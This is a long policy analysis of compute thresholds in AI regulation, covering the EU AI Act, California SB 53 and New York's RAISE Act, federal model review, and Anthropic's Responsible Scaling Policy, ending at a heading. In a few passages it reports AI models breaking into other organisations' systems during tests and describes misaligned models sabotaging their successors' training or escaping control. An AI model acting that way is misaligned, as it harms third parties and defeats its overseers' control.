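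The Commission might still treat the larger and smaller models as one if the same company made both, because under its guidelines whatever a provider develops from a large pretraining run counts as part of the same model. The Commission also acknowledges there that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a different company made the smaller model, the Commission would probably have to designate it.

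A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to exceed 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as the cutoff. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

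The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee how such extensive changes would affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should plan for smaller changes. Such planning matters most for models that anyone can download, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. Several companies could also transform a model without any of them meeting the test. If three companies in succession each added 30 percent to the compute of the version they received, the total compute would more than double.

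### The case for starting with compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, make the fullest case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. Larger models trained on more data tend to be more capable across a wide range of tasks, and greater capability creates more ways to cause harm. Compute is also known before training, and outsiders can check it, for instance against a cloud provider's records.

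With a compute threshold, most universities and start-ups would also never have to check whether the systemic-risk duties apply to a model they trained themselves, because they could not afford to train one that large. In the hardware example, 10,000 chips running for 29 days use about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

Evading the threshold is harder for developers further above it. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to give up 90 percent of its compute, and much of the resulting capability unless it found a more efficient method. A developer at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut its training data by 5 percent and lose very little. A compute threshold is therefore best at catching the models furthest above it, which are also the ones most likely to be dangerous.

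The Commission makes a similar argument for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable measure at present, partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure. The guidelines draw on advice about classifying models from a pool of experts assembled by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria that small companies could apply easily.

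Heim and Koessler would use the compute threshold as an initial filter. Crossing it leads to notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and these results, rather than compute alone, inform the choice of safeguards. Some false alarms are acceptable, because the provider of a harmless model can rebut the presumption. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because it may go unexamined until it has done damage.

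### Duties that grow with the risk

The Commission interprets Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks as continuous throughout a model's life, with measures "effective, adequate, and proportionate" to the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way and may receive more questions from the regulator.

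Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a company that has signed the Code examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it normally defines *risk tiers*, measurable levels based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company plans ahead for more dangerous models. The company also writes acceptance criteria, which determine whether it can go ahead with the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and reassess, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

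The acceptance decision must include a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, the tests may have underestimated it, or its safeguards may fail. Suppose a company sets a tier at cyber tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, and estimates from its tests that its model can manage two-hour tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone raised the estimate from about two hours to about 14. A company that had tested with the smaller budget and doubled the result for safety would still have placed its model in the wrong tier.

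Signatories also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after compute increases by a given amount or access widens. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, and update the report if its conclusions no longer hold. They must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They can do less testing on a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

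A duty to keep monitoring a risk is of little use if nobody in the company is responsible for it. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the process is adequate. The people responsible must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns these requirements into a checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

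These duties are only partly continuous, because the tiers are themselves thresholds, which the company chooses. The company may proceed once the risk is acceptable, and the Code, unlike the British ALARP duty, does not clearly require it to reduce the risk further, even if the next safeguard is cheap. The Code also sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so a company eager to release a model has reason to write lenient criteria. The company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, so the Office's technical judgement is important.

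### Whether the Act is truly based on risk

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. He objects that it does not properly weigh risks against benefits, draws on little empirical evidence and sorts AI into fixed categories in advance. The 10^25 threshold is open to the same criticism, because it classifies a model by how much computation went into training it, without an estimate of the harm or good it might do.

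Defenders can reply that the threshold only decides where scrutiny starts. The provider can rebut the presumption, the Commission can designate smaller models, and the safeguards should depend on the risk the provider finds. A filter would serve no purpose if every model first needed a detailed assessment. Ebers also thinks the Act contains enough tools to apply it in a genuinely risk-based way.

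This is a good answer to the claim that the Act treats compute as if it were risk. It is less convincing on evidence, because no one has shown that expected harm changes at 10^25 FLOP. It also does not fully answer the objection about benefits. American regulators can compare the cost of shielding with a price per person-rem, but the Code gives providers no similar way to decide when further risk reduction is worth the cost. The word "proportionate" leaves much of that decision to the company and the AI Office.

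### Coverage and signatories

In December 2024 the Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These are outside estimates, since companies often keep training compute secret. Many more models exceed the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had found at least 201 that did and another 126 that might.

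Companies that had signed the Code by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, but the Act still applies to the company.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

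The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

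The requests came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Google reported a similar incident in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that have not reached the market. But the guidelines count a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run and expect providers to manage risk throughout. If a model causes harm before release, its provider could cite the definition and the Commission could cite the guidelines, but only the definition is binding.

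On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Staffing limits how far the Commission can use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each model that Epoch AI had counted a year earlier. Checking whether a training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP may take a few documents and some arithmetic, but deciding whether a company's safety margin is large enough takes specialists who can test the model and challenge the company's assumptions. By October, critics were faulting the Commission for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

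### Moving the threshold

Legislators meant 10^25 to be provisional. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and be supplemented with benchmarks. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

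It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If it is meant to identify only "state of the art" models, it has to rise as leading developers use more compute. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so if the threshold is meant to prevent harm by catching models that reach a fixed level of danger, it has to fall.

The choice of threshold matters less if the duties above it grow with the risk. The provider of a modest model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission and run some tests, but would need few expensive safeguards. If the paperwork is heavy regardless of the risk, the pressure to raise the threshold will be stronger. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption for every model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without making any of them safer.

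## The 10^26 line in American law

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, and California and New York later wrote it into law. The state laws require less of developers than the European Act does, mainly that they publish a safety plan and follow it. The threshold may already be too high to cover some of the most capable models.

### From an executive order to state law

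Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report how they protected it against theft and how it performed in safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order directed the Commerce Department to keep these technical conditions up to date, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the department had changed either figure.

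State legislators kept the 10^26 threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 also required a training cost of more than $100 million, and so did the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The final version of RAISE dropped the cost test. At the prices assumed earlier for a European training run (about $14 million for 10^25 operations), 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If computation became half as expensive, the same run would cost $70 million and the June bill would not have covered it. The June bill also covered some cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, but the final version has no separate rule for them.

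California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to closely match SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a third such law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
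| Revenue test for the fullest duties | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | The same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident | The same |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
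| Changing the compute test | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | Probably the legislature, though a new state office can make rules under the law |

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but neither state specifies how probable a risk must be to qualify.

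SB 53 excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which makes the test partly one of marginal risk. Under the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the other source can't be a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same dangerous advice. Without this rule, every developer could treat the others' models as the baseline, which is one weakness of marginal-risk tests.

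SB 53's definition of a foundation model also leaves a gap that the executive order did not have. A model trained only on DNA sequences probably isn't general enough to qualify, so the law would not apply to it however much computation its training used.

### Duties above and below 10^26

SB 53 places almost no duties on a developer whose models all used 10^26 operations or fewer. A developer that crosses the threshold but has revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and must not punish certain employees for raising concerns.

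Above $500 million, a developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the capability thresholds the company uses, what the company does when a model reaches them, how it involves outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

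The revenue test can misclassify a well-funded newcomer. Suppose a start-up that has raised $2 billion and had $20 million in revenue last year is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It can afford a full safety programme but has only the lighter duties. The section on civil penalties also covers only large developers, so it sets no fine if the start-up fails to report an incident.

Neither law requires a developer to reduce risk to any particular level. If a large company stated in its framework that it would accept a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, SB 53 would require it to publish that number and act consistently with it, but not to install a cheap safeguard that halved the chance. An earlier version of New York's bill banned unreasonable risk and might have required such a safeguard, but the final law omits the ban.

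*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the results and gives the state some means of checking. Legislators can write stricter rules once they know more. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* generally approves of the law but warns that companies' reports may become a formality. This seems more likely if the state lacks the staff to question them.

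New York may be better placed to add detail. It is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer RAISE (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, so the department could make the duties above the threshold more demanding without new legislation.

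### How a fixed threshold erodes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when legislators set the threshold would take 10^25 about 15 months later (log 10/log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

The Reason Foundation uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months. OpenAI found the same rate in a 2020 study of image recognition systems, most of which predate modern language models.

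| Time since the threshold was set | Operations needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Operations needed if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the slower rate, the compute needed for the capability would take almost four and a half years to fall below 10^25 operations. The sixfold estimate is more relevant to current models, but it is an average for benchmark performance, and nobody knows whether it holds for a skill such as designing a pathogen. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so others may need longer to reach the same efficiency.

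California's first review of the threshold is due on 1 January 2027, 15 months after the governor signed SB 53. If efficiency improved sixfold a year over that period, a developer could then use about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations at the time of signing. SB 53 would impose no duties on the developer for training the new model, although the model would still be above the European threshold.

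The count also leaves out some sources of capability. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but not the computation a model uses to answer a question. It also defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use. If one company builds on a model that another company trained, the finished model might therefore exceed 10^26 in total without either company owing the duties of a frontier developer.

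Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a broader case against such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, because developers have improved their data and training methods. In her view, setting a compute threshold requires people to predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and they have a poor record of doing so. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining several indicators to measure risk.

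Hooker's argument is strongest against treating 10^26 as the point where danger begins. It is weaker against using the number as a first filter, an approach Heim and Koessler defend, but even a filter has to select most of the models that matter. The executive order's threshold suited this purpose in 2023 because it was above existing models and would have covered much larger successors. It works less well if developers reach the next level of capability without much more computation.

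### Frontier models that used less

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many had used considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

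In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that the first version of Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that Anthropic's newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold.

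Anthropic's status under SB 53 probably does not change. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training even one model that will exceed 10^26, and Anthropic has very likely done so. Its revenue is far above $500 million. It therefore still has to publish a framework, comply with it and protect employees who report dangers.

The disclosure matters more for individual models, because most of SB 53's duties apply to a "frontier model". The company's framework has to cover its frontier models. The law requires transparency reports, summaries of internal use and incident reports only for frontier models, though it encourages developers to report incidents involving other models. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations falls outside all of these duties, even if it is among the most capable in the world.

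The main part of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could help someone kill thousands of people, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition. The whistleblower rules use a wider definition that covers any foundation model, so they would still protect an Anthropic employee who warned the attorney general about such a model.

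Anthropic usually publishes a system card for a new model anyway, so the public may lose little information for now. But Anthropic could publish less about a model below the threshold without violating SB 53. A company can choose to apply its framework to smaller models. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, but it is unclear whether California could enforce the part of the framework about models the law does not otherwise cover.

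The consequences are greater for a company with no model above 10^26. Suppose a competitor matched Anthropic's efficiency and trained only models of 8 × 10^25 operations, which could be as dangerous as Anthropic's. The competitor would not be a frontier developer, so it would not have to produce a framework or report incidents, and its employees would not have SB 53's whistleblower protections.

Kaplan's figures are also relevant to California's review. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes so that the definition of a frontier model "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A threshold can be set to follow the leading developers or to follow a fixed level of danger. These aims conflict in Europe, but both are reasons for a lower threshold in California, at least on the evidence from Anthropic. Other developers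 may still use far more computation for similar results, but a definition that misses some of the leading models at one of the leading companies does not meet SB 53's standard.

### Lowering or replacing the threshold

In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed lowering the compute threshold and adding tests based on spending. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 without a spending test would cover many more developers, because many start-ups could afford a $14 million training run. A spending test would exempt those that spend little overall but still cover a start-up with $2 billion in funding and almost no revenue.

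Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a more thorough change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), also for the Carnegie Endowment. They would base coverage on characteristics of the company rather than the model, such as its spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk depends on what a company does between releases, including how it uses its models internally and whether it can prevent their theft. A trigger based on one training run is poorly suited to regulating these activities.

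A company-based rule can cover many more models than a compute threshold. Suppose Company A has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and five with 5 × 10^25, and Company B has trained six with 5 × 10^25. SB 53's duties for frontier models apply to one of A's models and none of B's. If both companies spend enough, a company-based rule could cover all 12, and it would not need to change each time training became more efficient.

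A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how legislators might write such a test. It lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research or earned from AI products, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training above 10^26 operations, a figure that a commission could adjust. A separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems helps exclude large companies whose AI products are harmless.

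Company-based tests would still miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model, which was Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047. SB 53's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need further legislation.

Legislators could also keep the compute threshold and update it more often. SB 53 requires yearly recommendations, but only the legislature can act on them. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Removing that power kept the decision with legislators but made the threshold slower to change.

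If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the state resets the threshold each January to match a fixed capability, the threshold will be almost six times too high by the end of December. If the legislature takes another year to act on each recommendation, the threshold will be up to 36 times too high. An agency that reset it every three months would keep it less than 1.6 times too high, because 6^0.25 is about 1.57.

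Frequent changes to the threshold make it harder for developers to plan. A company might start training below the threshold and finish above it because the threshold fell during training. The state could avoid this by applying the figure in force when training began. SB 53 already requires the California Department of Technology to consider whether developers can determine in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria closely follow the advice of Bommasani and colleagues. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

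California may drop the threshold. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Universal standards would cover models below the 10^26 line, but the burden on small developers would depend on what the standards require, and California has yet to write them.

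### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could override all of these state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule made under one, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

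Congress does not appear to have passed a law displacing SB 53 or RAISE by early December 2026. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. But the threat of pre-emption may discourage other states from passing laws that a court or Congress could soon undo.

Three provisions of SB 53 are meant to limit conflict with federal law. The statute does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must align the statute's definitions with federal ones as far as its purposes allow, though there is no federal threshold so far.

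### Federal review without a public threshold

Since June 2026 the federal government has dealt with leading models case by case. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

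Reviewing each model individually has advantages when risk rises smoothly. Officials can test what a model does when given good tools and plenty of computation, and can consider how well defenders have prepared. They can examine a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and let a harmless one trained with 2 × 10^26 go ahead. Such review also remains useful as training methods improve.

A company planning to spend $140 million on a training run can work out beforehand that SB 53 will apply and what it will have to publish, but not whether federal officials will ask it to delay the release or which safeguards would satisfy them. If a model would earn $10 million a day, a delay of 19 days, the length of Anthropic's withdrawal, would postpone or lose $190 million in revenue, while the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

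Secrecy adds to the problem. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Without published criteria, a company can't show that officials treated it more harshly than a competitor, and the public can't judge whether they were too lenient. Britain's nuclear regulator also judges plants case by case, but it publishes the principles its inspectors apply.

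## Anthropic's move from fixed capability tiers to regular risk reports

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each developer decide most of its content. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's policy tied safeguards to fixed levels of capability. Anthropic then replaced most of that system with regular reports on how much risk its models pose.

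### Safety levels and an implied pause

METR developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state in advance which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR expected such voluntary promises to be insufficient on their own.

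Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, and required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

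If a model reached a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would hold back training or release. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

To keep a model from passing a threshold between two rounds of tests, the 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as extra computation. The tests were meant to detect when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months and a sixfold increase about 9.8, so the model would be tested again before it reached the threshold.

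Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because it could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the margin. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) called the risk from this lapse minimal, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

### The third level and Claude Opus 4

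The October 2024 revision also required Anthropic to make a positive argument that a model was far enough below the threshold, so doubt counted in favour of more safeguards. Until then, the policy had relied on tests chosen in advance.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give novices substantial help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its network, to make the model harder to steal.

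Further testing did not settle the question. Claude models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. On Epoch AI's scale, the best models gain about 14 points a year, so by the end of a nine-month trial they would score roughly ten points higher than the best models at its start. Anthropic (2026) called this problem a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained the rewrite.

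A threshold in the middle of this zone still pushed Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have put off, and the company considered the burden reasonable. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and its own uncertainty made its case weak.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. The main changes are as follows.

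| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses, with an exception for competitors that press ahead | No general promise to pause |
| Future capability levels | Each level has its own required safeguards | The whole industry should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Part of the planned ASL-4 | A recommendation to the industry |
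| ASL-3 protections | Required above the threshold | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them |
| Assessment of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, tied to thresholds | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's earlier commitment was weaker than it sounded because it allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

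Several commitments remain firm under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision. The company must keep its ASL-3 protections, publish Risk Reports, let staff report violations anonymously, and commission an outside check roughly once a year on whether it has followed its own procedures. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals for security and other safety work, and grades its progress on them. It had met two of the goals by April.

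Other commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their overall protection and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

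That last commitment comes closest to a continuous duty. It resembles the British expectation that employers follow relevant good practice, and it applies at any level of capability. But it does not cover a cheap safeguard that no competitor has adopted, which a British employer would still have to consider.

### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still contains capability thresholds, and the one for automated AI research shows how difficult they are to write. Version 2.1 had a lower threshold, at which a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, at which AI dramatically accelerated progress. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

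This could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic chose the second meaning in April. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. By the company's estimate for Mythos Preview, doubling the rate would require roughly a 40-fold gain in productivity.

The July revision also settled whether AI would cross the threshold by offsetting a slowdown in progress. If progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the overall trend would be constant and might well stay so. A model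 can also reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Version 3.0 of the policy also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a reference to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had assessed under earlier versions without a formal threshold. The policy therefore had no cyber threshold that could have required Anthropic to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, as it did in April 2026.

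### What a Risk Report covers

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic currently offers, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and might, for instance, sabotage the training of its successor. For each danger, Anthropic describes what the models can do, its safeguards and how well they work. It then estimates the risk that remains, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk.

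This last step resembles the justification principle in radiation protection, but the policy has no equivalent of ALARA. Anthropic could conclude that a model's benefits exceed its risks and still leave out an affordable safeguard.

Anthropic's policy lets it argue that its models add little to the danger because competitors offer similar ones. SB 53 rules out this kind of comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk. Under the policy, Anthropic must still acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the comparison helps to justify going ahead, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board of directors and the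 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

AI can advance considerably between reports, even though a report every three to six months is frequent by the standards of most regulation. If the length of tasks that agents can manage keeps growing about sevenfold a year, it will grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. Anthropic therefore publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

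A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases. Anthropic may have to withhold some details because a full account of its safeguards would help people evade them. At least 200 employees see the complete report.

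### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

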